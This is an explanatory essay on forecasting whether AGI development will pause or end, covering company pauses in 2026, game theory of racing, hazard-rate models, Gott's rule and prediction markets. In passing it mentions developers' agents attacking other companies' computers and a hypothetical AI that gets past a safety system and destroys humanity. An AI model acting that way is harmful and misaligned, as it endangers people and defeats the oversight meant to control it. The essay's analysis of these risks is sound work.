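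The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's leaders were determined to race to superintelligence regardless, American developers would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the race, while the United States tried to slow China down.

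The two sides disagree mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei thinks the risks can become very small "with the right choices", and Lifland takes him to mean that a slowdown in the United States alone could be enough. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Anthropic's approach could work if a year of extra care is enough, but no company or country can secure ten years alone.

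An early pause by American developers would leave little time to negotiate with China. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and the talks that led to the 1987 missile treaty took six years, including a long break. If talks with China failed, American developers would restart with a smaller lead and less room to go slowly. But China has little reason to believe American fears about superintelligence while American companies are racing to build it. The case for an early pause therefore depends on whether China would respond within months, which nobody has tested.

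### Why rivals keep going

Two companies can both refuse to pause even when both would prefer a joint pause. Each cell in the table below lists company A's payoff first and company B's second. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing, because continuing wins it B's customers. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. A therefore does better by continuing in either case, and so does B. Both continue and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each if both had paused.

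A law could change this by imposing a penalty worth 2 on any company that continued. If B paused, A would then get 3 by pausing and 2 by continuing. If B continued, A would get 0 by pausing and −1 by continuing. Both companies would therefore pause.

Fear could also change the outcome, but less reliably. Suppose both companies thought racing ahead alone was so dangerous that it was worth only 2 instead of 4. Each would then prefer to match the other's choice. If A thinks B will pause with probability p, it expects 3p from pausing and 2p + (1 − p) from continuing, so it should pause only if p is above one half. Even frightened companies therefore need good evidence about their rivals, which they lack. OpenAI complained in its November statement that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies were applying comparable standards, and said its September pause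 had come "at a real competitive cost".

In 2026, companies stopped some of their work although no law required it. This is consistent with the first table, because the pauses were short and helped the companies that made them. A developer whose agents attack other companies' computers risks lawsuits and lost customers, and one that guards its weights badly may lose them to a rival. Investors don't seem to have minded Anthropic's delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, though index funds also had to buy the shares that day because Anthropic was joining MSCI's global indexes. A pause of several years would be much more expensive and would benefit each company far less.

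Concern about safety can itself be a reason to continue, as RogerDearnaley argues in a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Suppose Anthropic thinks the chance of a good outcome is 80% if it builds AGI first, but only 60% if a rival does. Stopping would then make sense only if it was likely enough to make the others stop too. If a joint stop raised the chance of a good outcome to 95%, Anthropic's decision to stop would need at least a 57% chance of bringing one about.

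But any company that trusts itself more than its rivals can use the same argument, so they could all continue, each believing it was acting responsibly. Amodei answers that a leading company can encourage others to adopt better practices. He says that when new recruits tell rival companies that a particular safety practice drew them to Anthropic, the rivals become more interested in it. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic could set a good example from second place, and that its best practices are still far from good enough to justify speeding up the race.

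### Whether outsiders can check a pause

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic simply finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Release dates would not show whether Anthropic had really paused, because releases come months after the work and companies time them for other reasons.

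The best evidence that the delay is real is Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company told investors on 26 October that it had recently put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal liability, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic rescheduled something. An employee who knew that the delay was fake could also expose it. But none of this shows how much work the delay held up, or whether Anthropic's preparations will be good enough in January.

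Embedded evaluators with employee-like access could find out more by looking at the training schedule and asking staff about it. Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators. Outsiders would still depend on what the evaluators were free to publish.

The waiting period is harder to check than a delay to pretraining. The methods in MIRI's draft treaty could detect a large pretraining run because it occupies thousands of chips for months. A breach of the waiting period could be as small as one researcher asking a new model to improve a training method. An evaluator would need records of how employees used the model and have to decide whether each task was safety research or a way of making the next model more capable.

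## Combining the possible endings into one forecast

AGI development can end in several ways, and whichever comes first can prevent the others. For example, a ban that starts in 2028 and holds would stop developers from reaching AGI in 2030. A forecaster therefore can't estimate each ending separately and add up the results.

### Competing hazards

Statisticians deal with this problem by using hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something ends, given that it has not ended yet. Suppose each possible ending has a constant yearly hazard h, and H is the sum of all the hazards. Then

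chance that the work is still under way after t years = e^(−Ht)

chance that ending k has come first by then = (hₖ / H) × (1 − e^(−Ht))

The second formula takes the chance that something has ended the work and gives each ending a share in proportion to its hazard.

The hazards in this example are invented to show the method. They add up to 12% a year.

| Ending | Invented yearly hazard | Chance within ten years if nothing else could happen first | Chance that it comes first within ten years |
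|---|---|---|---|
| AGI reached | 8% | 55% | 47% |
| Stall or lost funding | 2% | 18% | 12% |
| Prohibition | 1.5% | 14% | 9% |
| Outside shock, such as a war | 0.5% | 5% | 3% |

The chance that the work is still under way after ten years is e^(−1.2), or 30%. Adding up the third column would give a 92% chance that it has ended by then, rather than 70%, because the sum counts some futures twice, such as those in which a ban would have come in year four and a war in year seven.

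The hazard for AGI also affects the chance of every other ending. At 8% a year, AGI would have an even chance of arriving by about 2035 if nothing else intervened. The LEAP experts' forecast of roughly a 40% chance by 2050 implies a hazard of about 2% a year. Using 2% instead of 8% in the example lowers the chance of AGI within ten years from 47% to 15% and raises the combined chance of the other three endings from 23% to 30%. These endings become more likely, even though their hazards are unchanged, because they have more time to happen before AGI does.

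Real hazards change over time. The physicist Carlton Caves gives the general formula for survival in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), which replaces Ht with the hazard added up over the whole period. The timing of the hazard then matters as well as its total. If the AGI hazard were 16% a year for five years and zero for the next five, the chance of reaching AGI within the decade would be 51%. If the five years at zero came first, the chance would be 41%, because the other endings could happen during the five years before AGI was possible.

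### Halts that end

The example so far treats every ending as final, but investors can come back and governments can repeal laws. Suppose halted work resumes at a rate of 20% a year, so that the average halt lasts five years. Let W be the chance that work is under way, S the chance that it has stopped short of AGI, and A the chance that developers have reached AGI. The yearly rates of change are

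W: 0.2S − 0.12W

S: 0.04W − 0.2S

A: 0.08W

Starting from W = 1, the results after ten years are as follows.

| After ten years | No restarts | Restarts at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI reached | 47% | 50% |
| Halted | 23% | 9% |
| Under way | 30% | 40% |

Even with restarts, work has a 23% chance of halting at some point during the decade. But most of those halts end by year ten, and some of the resumed work has reached AGI by then.

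The difference is larger over the long run. Without restarts, a third of all futures end in a halt, because halts make up a third of the total hazard. With restarts at a constant rate, no halt lasts forever and developers always reach AGI eventually. If one halt in five were permanent, the chance of a permanent end before AGI would be

(0.2 × 4%) / (8% + 0.2 × 4%) = 9%

A forecaster who counted every pause as a permanent end would therefore say 33% when the answer was 9%. Counting pauses as ends would also inflate the hazard. OpenAI paused part of its work at least twice in 2026, so its hazard would be at least two endings a year, even though it is still building frontier models.

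The restart rate is probably not constant. The AI winters suggest that development recovers more slowly after a halt caused by disappointment, whereas companies that stop because of a security problem may resume within weeks. A halt that has lasted 20 years is also less likely to end within the next year than one that began last month, because the researchers will have found other jobs.

The forecast also depends on what counts as an ending. There is about a 60% chance that the effort will have either reached AGI or halted by year ten. But if developers go on to superintelligence after AGI, as they probably would, the chance that frontier work will have stopped by then is only 9%.

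### Forecasting from age alone

We can also make a forecast using only how long the effort has lasted, without estimating any of these hazards. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed this method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Copernicus showed that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe, and astronomers have since assumed that people don't observe the universe from a special place. Gott extended this assumption to time. If the moment when someone observes a thing isn't special, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the thing's lifetime.

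Gott had the idea in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that there was a 50% chance he was seeing it in the middle half of its life. In that case, it would stand for at least another two years and eight months, if three-quarters of its life had passed, and at most another 24 years, if only a quarter had. The Wall fell 20 years after his visit.

For 95% confidence, he uses the middle 95% of the lifetime. Between 1/40 and 39/40 of the lifetime has then passed, so the remaining time is between 1/39 of the present age and 39 times the present age. More generally,

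chance that the remaining time is at least Y times the present age = 1 / (1 + Y)

Most historians treat the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, 70 years before 2026, as the start of AI research. Counting from then, Gott's 95% interval for the remaining time is about 1.8 to 2,730 years, though other starting points are possible.

| Start | Age in late 2026 | 95% interval for the remaining time | Chance of ending within ten years |
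|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop | 70 years | 1.8 to 2,730 years | 13% |
| 2010, about when companies took up AGI again | 16 years | 5 months to 624 years | 38% |
| 2022, the release of ChatGPT | 4 years | 5 weeks to 156 years | 71% |

All three starting points are defensible. The 1956 date suits a forecast about the whole field, and the 2010 date suits one about the present companies. The rule gives no way to choose among them. It also gives a single figure for all kinds of ending combined, so it can't distinguish the chance of success from the chance of a ban.

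The main argument for the rule is its record. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) reports a test on the 313 world leaders in power the day Gott's original paper came out. The 95% interval was right for 295 of the 312 leaders whose cases he could decide, or 94.6%. Of the 44 New York plays running that same day, 40 had since closed, and the interval was right for all 40.

Caves replies that outcomes easily fall inside such wide intervals. He argues that Gott's rule holds only when the observer doesn't know the thing's age. An observer who does know it would start from prior beliefs about how long such things last and rule out the lifetimes that are already too short. His clearest example is a prisoner who knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes and wakes to find that 20 have passed. Gott's rule gives the prisoner a two-thirds chance of living at least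 ten more minutes, even though he has exactly ten left.

Caves also offered Gott a bet. In December 1999 he listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department and picked the six that were over ten years old. By Gott's rule, each had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet $1,000 on each dog that it would not, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, but Gott declined. In *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) reports that all six had died by mid-2008, before any could have doubled its age.

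Gott answers that the oldest dogs are special by definition, and that his rule applies to a random dog or to all 24 together. This defence works for the dogs but doesn't help much with AGI, because a forecast about AGI development concerns one effort of known age, not a random draw from a collection of efforts. Caves concludes that the rule is the best guess only when nobody can identify any relevant time scale. AGI development has several such time scales, including the few years for which spending on compute can keep growing at its present rate.

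Gott accepts that better data give better forecasts. On the same day in 1993, Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, so the rule gave a range of 3 to 4,953 more days in office. Using the American constitution and the records of earlier presidents, Gott narrowed this to between 226 and 2,796 days. Clinton left office 2,795 days later. Gott recommends his rule for cases with no such records, and nobody has records of how long other civilisations spent trying to build AGI. But forecasters still have evidence besides the date of a workshop.

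The moment when people apply the rule is also a problem. Gott would not use it at a wedding, because guests are there to see a marriage begin. People are asking how long AGI development will last because it has recently sped up and become very expensive, so they may be asking at an unusual moment. A reader commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that more people probably become interested in AI timing as AGI gets closer. If their number grows exponentially, the typical one lives only about one doubling time before the end.

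Monton and Roush (2001) object in *Gott's Doomsday Argument* that Gott has no right to assume that the human race will end at all. A forecast likewise has no right to assume that AGI development will end, since it might continue for as long as there are people to do it. That possibility matters mainly if AGI is unreachable and nobody finds that out.

Caves shows that Gott's rule amounts to a hazard of one divided by the present age. For an effort that is 70 years old, this is 1.4% a year, compared with 12% in the invented example, and it keeps falling as the effort gets older. Caves also describes a compromise in which the hazard falls somewhat with age but still depends on a natural time scale. For the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993, Gott's rule gives a 50% chance of lasting another 123 years. A constant hazard with a time scale of 60 years gives 13%, and one version of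 the compromise gives about 30%. A similar compromise would suit AGI development, but most of the difficulty would still be in choosing the time scale.

### Learning from years without success

A related method uses the number of failed attempts to estimate only the chance of success. The simplest version is Laplace's rule of succession. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(n + 2). If each year since 1956 counts as one attempt, AGI has a 1 in 72 chance of arriving in the next year. This is almost the same as the hazard from Gott's rule, and *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* also notes the resemblance.

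Laplace's rule gives the first attempt a 50% chance, which is far too high for a project as hard as AGI. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the American funder Open Philanthropy, lets the forecaster choose a more sensible starting point. Each attempt has the same unknown chance of success, and every failure makes a low value more likely. In the simplest version, with f as the chance for the first attempt,

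chance that the next attempt succeeds after n failures = 1 / (1/f + n)

Laplace's rule sets f, the chance of reaching AGI in the first year, to one half. After 70 years without AGI, this gives about a 12% chance of reaching it in the next ten. If a forecaster in 1956 would instead have given the first year a chance of 1 in 100, the result is about 6%, and with 1 in 300 it is about 3%. When the starting chance is low, 70 years without success don't change it much, so the forecast depends heavily on a guess about what that chance was in 1956.

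The estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Davidson measures attempts in researcher-years and compute as well as calendar years. If the next ten years bring as much research as the previous 70, Laplace's rule gives about a 50% chance of success in that decade when applied to researcher-years, compared with 12% when applied to calendar years. Davidson's central estimate in 2021 was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with other plausible assumptions giving 1% to 18%. He also considered versions in which AGI might be impossible or might require success at several separate problems.

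The priors are only "semi-informative" because they leave out most of what people know about how close present systems are to AGI. They are a useful check on excitement, but a poor guide once there is strong direct evidence. An 8% chance over 15 years is a hazard of just over half a percent a year. With that figure in the ten-year example, a halt would be about seven times as likely as AGI. Updating the calendar-year version for the years since 2021 would lower its estimate slightly, because the only new evidence it includes is that AGI has still not arrived. It leaves out AI's progress over the same period from failing most competition mathematics problems to solving research problems.

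*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* makes the related objection that the rule treats attempts as independent, although technology improves from one to the next. A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Epoch AI's explanation of Davidson's model, thinks that a "first trial" for AGI has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability, and so calls the method useless. That is too harsh, because a forecaster can try many starting values and see how much the forecast changes. But it changes a lot, and past failures alone can't show which starting value is right.

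### Multiplying conditions

Forecasters can also list the things that would have to happen and multiply their chances. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, do this for the risk that AI destroys humanity, which in their usage includes leaving people unable to control their own destiny. They describe four "survival stories", each of which would prevent that outcome over the next few thousand years:

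- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals give it no reason to destroy people.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that does have such goals.

AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues therefore multiply the chance that a technical plateau fails by the chance that a cultural plateau fails given that the technical one has failed, and so on for the other two.

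Only the two plateaus would end the development of more powerful AI. The table uses the paper's sample forecasters. Its fourth column, which combines the two plateaus, is not in the paper.

| Sample forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau, if no technical one | Either plateau | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 99% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
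| Believes most in a cultural plateau | 5% | 30% | 34% | 48% |
| Believes most in alignment | 10% | 20% | 28% | 22% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 19% | 66% |

Disagreements compound when forecasters multiply. The strong optimist gives each story nine times the pessimist's chance, and the pessimist ends up with a chance of destruction 6,561 times the optimist's. (The paper's text applies this factor to survival by mistake. The optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's.)

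These plateaus are much more demanding than the halts in the ten-year example, because they have to last for thousands of years. For a ban to have even a 50% chance of lasting 1,000 years, the yearly chance of a restart would have to stay below about 1 in 1,400. The example uses a yearly chance of 20%, which is nearly 300 times as high. Cappelen and colleagues admit that none of their examples of societies learning from accidents has shaped a technology for anywhere near 1,000 years. Finding a ten-year ban plausible is therefore not a reason to give a cultural plateau the same probability.

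An event can also be hard to assign to a single story. If AI research struggles because nobody will fund it, Cappelen and colleagues would accept either plateau label. This ambiguity doesn't distort the forecast as long as the forecaster counts the event only once.

### Endings that share causes

Multiplying probabilities gives the wrong answer when a forecaster treats linked events as independent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a worldwide halt requires both the United States and China to stop, and each has a 20% chance of stopping. Multiplying gives 4%. But the United States would be most likely to stop as part of an agreement with China. If China had a 60% chance of stopping whenever the United States did, the chance of both stopping would be 12%.

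Multiplying the probabilities of a long list of requirements can make almost anything look unlikely. Someone who names ten things that AGI requires, such as enough chips, enough electricity and no war, and gives each an 80% chance, will get 11% for all ten. But the supplies of chips and electricity both depend partly on investors and governments wanting AGI, so if the first nine requirements have been met, the tenth probably has a better than 80% chance. Developers may also find a way round a missing item.

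Treating the possible endings as independent can also make the combined chance too high. Suppose a stall, a collapse in funding and a ban each have a 20% chance over some period. If they are independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one happens. If they would only happen together, because of the same disappointment or disaster, the chance is 20%.

The competing-risks formulas have a similar weakness, because they use a single set of hazards and a forecaster is usually unsure which set is right. Suppose present methods are equally likely to keep working or to stop working soon. The hazards below are again invented, and they average to the same values as in the original example.

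| | Methods keep working | Methods run out | Average of the two outcomes | Original example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly hazard of AGI | 15% | 1% | | 8% |
| Yearly hazard of a stall or lost funding | 0.5% | 3.5% | | 2% |
| Yearly hazard of a ban or outside shock | 2% | 2% | | 2% |
| AGI reached within ten years | 71% | 7% | 39% | 47% |
| Halted by year ten, without restarts | 12% | 40% | 26% | 23% |
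| Still under way | 17% | 52% | 35% | 30% |

The chance of AGI falls by eight percentage points although the average hazards are the same. If methods work, AGI usually arrives early, so the high hazard applies for only part of the ten years, whereas the low hazard applies for nearly all of them if methods don't work. A forecaster who found the work still under way at year ten should also put the chance that methods had run out at about 75%, and cut the AGI hazard from 8% to 4.5% a year. This is a better reason than Gott's to lower a hazard with age, because it depends on what the forecaster believes about the technology.

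The hazard of a ban depends partly on how well AI is working, so it would not stay at 2% in both columns. Cappelen and colleagues consider accidents one of the likelier routes to a ban. Small accidents are common but rarely lead to bans, and accidents large enough to do so are much less likely. More capable systems can cause larger accidents, so a forecaster who raises the hazard of AGI should probably raise the hazard of a ban as well. If AI stalled, voters and governments would have less to fear and less reason to ban it.

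Better safety can also make a ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody halts development, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, but a forecaster who raises the chance that oversight works also has to adjust the chance of a ban.

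A forecaster can account for some of these links by describing a few possible worlds, as in the table, and estimating the hazards separately within each. Some events could still bring about several endings at once. A war over Taiwan, for example, could cut off both chips and funding and lead governments to take over the remaining data centres. A forecaster should count such a war once, as an outside shock, rather than adding it again to the hazards of lost funding and prohibition.

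## Why forecasts of a halt are unreliable

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AGI development will end, but a few forecasts about short safety pauses have reached their deadlines. These did well until 2026 and then seem to have failed, though how badly depends on how the questions were worded.

### Forecasts that have come due

Two Metaculus users, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), asked in *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because it had detected dangerous capabilities. None did. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) asked whether any of the three would announce a halt to all training runs above a certain size, for safety reasons, before 2026. The forecast fell from 4% in January 2025 to 2.5% in June, when 85 people had taken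 part, and to 0.1% by the autumn. None of the companies announced such a halt before 2026.

Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet real money on events, offered a similar contract with a deadline of 1 January 2027. It pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 10 cents implies a chance of roughly 10%. The price was 10 cents on 3 June 2026, according to ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?*, and 13 cents five days later, according to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. OpenAI's first pause began six weeks after that.

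The contract covers much more than a halt to frontier training. Under the full terms, set out in Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, it pays if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind has "paused development or training on any model", or paused any other AI research, for safety reasons. A pause of any length or size counts. Company announcements and New York Times reporting both count as evidence, but the short version that traders see mentions only the newspaper. It is unclear whether Kalshi has paid out.

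The table compares Kalshi's terms with the Metaculus wording, as if Metaculus had set its deadline a year later.

| Event in 2026 | Kalshi: any safety pause in training or research | Metaculus: a halt to all training runs above some size |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, announced in August | Yes | Arguable, because pretraining was not clearly included |
| Anthropic's pause in its higher-risk training environments | Yes | No |
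| OpenAI's 11-day pause from 20 September | Yes | Arguable, because it covered the most capable models but only work with tools |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining, announced in November | Arguable, because the training had not begun | Probably not, because it covered only one new model |

The answer depends on how the question is worded. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, had an option on a capabilities pause of at least a month in 2026, but it defined a pause as an agreement, so none of these events would count because each company acted alone. Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* counts even a delayed product, but only from a company with a market value above $100 billion or yearly revenue above $50 billion. OpenAI had the clearest pauses of the year but might not qualify, because it has no listed shares and expects revenue of $35 billion.

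Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* reports that in January 2026 a Kalshi trader called the question "so weird" because, in the trader's view, companies routinely pause development over safety concerns. If they do, the contract should arguably have paid out long before July. The price therefore reflected guesses about how Kalshi would apply its rules as well as the chance of a pause.

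OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a serious alert has since made pauses more routine. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the limit applies to evaluations as well as training runs. Under Kalshi's terms, every such stop would count as a pause for safety reasons. The same contract for 2027 would very likely pay out if OpenAI disclosed the stops, but the payout would give almost no information about whether AGI development was ending.

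### How much one surprise proves

The Brier score is a common way to mark forecasts:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.95 | 0.0006 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

If the pauses of 2026 count, Kalshi's 10% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81, the same total penalty as 81 forecasts of 10% for events that didn't happen. Averaging this with the 0.0006 for Metaculus' 2.5% forecast gives about 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always forecasting 50%.

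Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. A forecaster who gives ten events a 10% chance each, and sees one of them happen, gets an average Brier score of 0.09. No other single probability applied to all ten would have scored better. If the events are independent, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 65% chance of seeing at least one of them happen.

The pause is still evidence that the 10% forecast was too low. Suppose someone was 80% sure that the true chance was 10%, and thought that otherwise it was 50%. A pause is five times as likely if the chance was 50%, so after seeing one they should be only 44% sure that it was 10%. Several missed forecasts from the same summer would add little further evidence, because companies tend to pause in response to the same incidents and to each other.

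The Brier score also hardly distinguishes between very small probabilities, though the differences between them matter a great deal for rare events. If a company had announced a halt at the end of 2025, a forecast of 0.1% would have scored 0.998 and one of 2.5% would have scored 0.95, although the second probability is 25 times the first. A logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, would have been 6.9 for the first and 3.7 for the second.

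### Odds on longer halts

Forecasts of longer halts often come from very few people. In March 2026, the Manifold market *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* put the chance of a moratorium before 2034 at 23%, based on trades by nine people. A binding halt or limit counts only if the United States, China, the European Union and Britain support it, or if a smaller group supports it and is committed to enforcing it against everyone else. The rules set no minimum duration, so a moratorium that collapsed after a month could count.

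The Manifold market *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?* stood at 24% in September 2025, with 54 traders. It resolves yes only if, before 2031, people act with the aim of stopping AI progress and capabilities stop improving worldwide for at least 12 months. The question's creator decides the outcome and admits the decision will be subjective. When someone asked about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan meant partly to slow American AI, the creator said it might count, but warned traders not to be confident about the ruling.

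These two probabilities are hard to reconcile. The second question has a deadline three years earlier and requires a halt that works for a year, yet its odds were slightly higher. It does allow more routes to a halt, including sabotage and agreements between companies. In March 2026, the ten traders in Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* put the chance of an American-Chinese agreement to restrict frontier research before 2027 at 6%. That implies about 8% a year, compared with 3.4% a year for the moratorium. The rate may be higher because the agreement's conditions are easier to meet, or because of the habits of those ten traders.

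A few trades can move a small prediction market a long way. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* copied the Metaculus question so that people could bet on it. The price was 12% after 57 people had traded and 4% after 59 had. The odds should fall as a deadline gets closer, but the Metaculus forecast for the same event was 4% in January 2025 and moved far less over the next five months.

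Using real money does little to make a market's forecast reliable if people trade very little of it. In the 24 hours before ClearMarket recorded the price, people traded $4 worth of Kalshi's pause contract. By late February, they had traded $27,258 worth since the market opened in December 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes another market, on how often Elon Musk would tweet in one week, where people had traded $686,000, about 25 times as much. Sarma and colleagues warn that people with a stake in AI companies can cheaply distort prices in markets with little trading, and may want to if the prices attract publicity.

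Metaculus usually has more participants. In June 2026, 106 of them put the chance of American restrictions on compute capacity before 2050 at about 40%. This forecast and the others cited here predate OpenAI's first pause, so they don't show how that summer's events changed people's minds.

### Too few cases to compare

Forecasters often start from a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the event happened. But they have no agreed reference class, or set of past cases to count, for a halt to AI development.

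A forecaster in June 2026 could have estimated the chance of a safety pause from how long developers had gone without one. Four companies had gone about three and a half years, or 14 company-years in total, without an announced halt to training. Laplace's rule of succession then gives about a 13% chance of at least one pause in the next seven months, or 2.3 company-years. This is close to the Kalshi price, although traders may have reached it some other way.

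By the end of July, that comparison was useless. A better comparison was with organisations that had just had a serious accident, which often stop. NASA, for example, grounded its space shuttles for more than two years after each of the two accidents that killed a crew. To use this comparison in June, a forecaster would have had to predict the accident.

Even when people agree on a reference class, it may contain very few cases. AI has had two winters in about 70 years, a rate of 2.9% a year, which implies a 25% chance of another within ten years. But with only two events, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.3% to 10% a year. The chance of another winter within ten years could then be from 3% to 64%, even if the conditions that caused the first two still applied. Past technology bans are also few, and they differ from each other at least as much as the winters do.

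### Decisions by a few people

A halt is hard to forecast because it could depend on very few people. A company's pause depends on a few executives, and a national one could depend on a president. An insurer can predict next year's car accidents fairly well because it averages over many drivers, but a forecaster of a halt has to predict individual decisions. Those people can change their minds, as Sam Altman did when he rejected a pause in 2023 but was open to slowing down by September 2026. They can also act with little notice. When the American government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, Anthropic itself had only about 90 minutes' warning.

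The people who make these decisions, and their staff, also know more about them than the people who bet on them. In July 2026 a White House teleprompter operator made more than $100,000 on Kalshi bets tied to Trump's speeches, according to CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order*. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American regulator, said such contracts carry "a heightened risk of manipulation" because they depend on one person's conduct. In November, at the regulator's request, Kalshi stopped offering bets on Trump's words.

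Kalshi doesn't let employees of the four developers trade its pause contract, though an employee could still tip off a friend. Bets by people with inside knowledge can make a price more accurate. But traders who can also influence the decision might choose the outcome that pays them, and even a two-day pause in a minor project would meet Kalshi's terms.

### Halts that outsiders can't see

OpenAI waited about three weeks to announce that its September pause had ended, so any outsider who forecast the end date during those weeks was predicting something that had already happened. Governments can hide much more for much longer, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons. A worldwide halt could therefore look complete to forecasters while one state continued development in secret.

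Permanent ends are hard to confirm even when nothing is secret, because no wait is long enough to show that something will never resume. Scheduled supersonic passenger flights ended with Concorde in 2003. More than 20 years later, it is still uncertain whether they have ended for good, since a company that hopes to revive them flew a supersonic test aircraft in 2025. The AI winter question involves a milder version of this problem. If AI is partway through a plateau at the end of 2030, the question will stay open until it is clear whether the plateau lasts 12 months.

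### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts about AI can affect AI development. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and researchers and also alert regulators. Their main example is Moore's Law, which began as an observation about how many components fitted on a chip. The semiconductor industry then used it for planning, and companies worked to keep up with it because they expected their rivals to. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

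A warning can also defeat itself. Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of arriving within five years if governments do nothing, and that a trusted forecaster publishes a probability f. Suppose also that governments respond with an effective ban with probability f/2. The chance of AGI is then

0.8 × (1 − f/2)

If the forecaster publishes 80%, the ban becomes likely enough to cut the chance to 48%. The only forecast that matches the chance it produces is 57%, the solution of f = 0.8 × (1 − f/2). To find it, the forecaster has to predict both how fast AI will improve and how governments will react to the forecast.

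If investors react more strongly than governments, a forecast of imminent AGI speeds up its arrival instead of delaying it, by bringing in money for chips and research. Both reactions seem plausible in 2026. Hassabis directs some of his urgent language at governments, but investors can hear it too.

Scores become misleading when a forecast changes the outcome. If a forecaster gives AGI a high chance and the warning persuades governments to ban it, that forecaster gets a bad score, while someone who paid no attention and gave it a low chance gets a good one.

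### Little reward for being right

Traders have less incentive to correct a bad price when they must wait years for the profit. Suppose prices on a real-money exchange implied a 23% chance of a moratorium before 2034, the same as on Manifold, and a trader thought the true chance was 10%. The trader could bet against a moratorium by paying 77 cents for a contract they expected to be worth 90 cents on average. The expected gain is 17%, but that is only about 2% a year over nearly eight years. Unless the exchange paid interest on the stake, the trader might earn more from a savings account and so leave the price uncorrected.

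Traders also have no reason to bet that a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe will end AGI development by killing nearly everyone, because they would be unable to collect their winnings. The market price of such an outcome would therefore be too low even if everyone privately agreed that the risk was high. Sites like Metaculus, which reward accuracy with points and reputation, have the same problem.

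### How far ahead people can forecast

Crowds have a good record on precise questions that close soon. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus' combined forecasts have been well calibrated on questions that have already closed, but they warn that forecasts of vague events decades away may not be as well calibrated.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that expert forecasts of politics and economics became little better than chance about five years ahead. His later work with colleagues, on forecasts of slow-changing events up to 25 years ahead, suggests that accuracy also depends on the subject. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. A treaty against AGI may be more like the acquisition of nuclear weapons, because it would take years of visible negotiation. A pause like OpenAI's, which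 came suddenly after an accident, gives long-range forecasters far less evidence to use.

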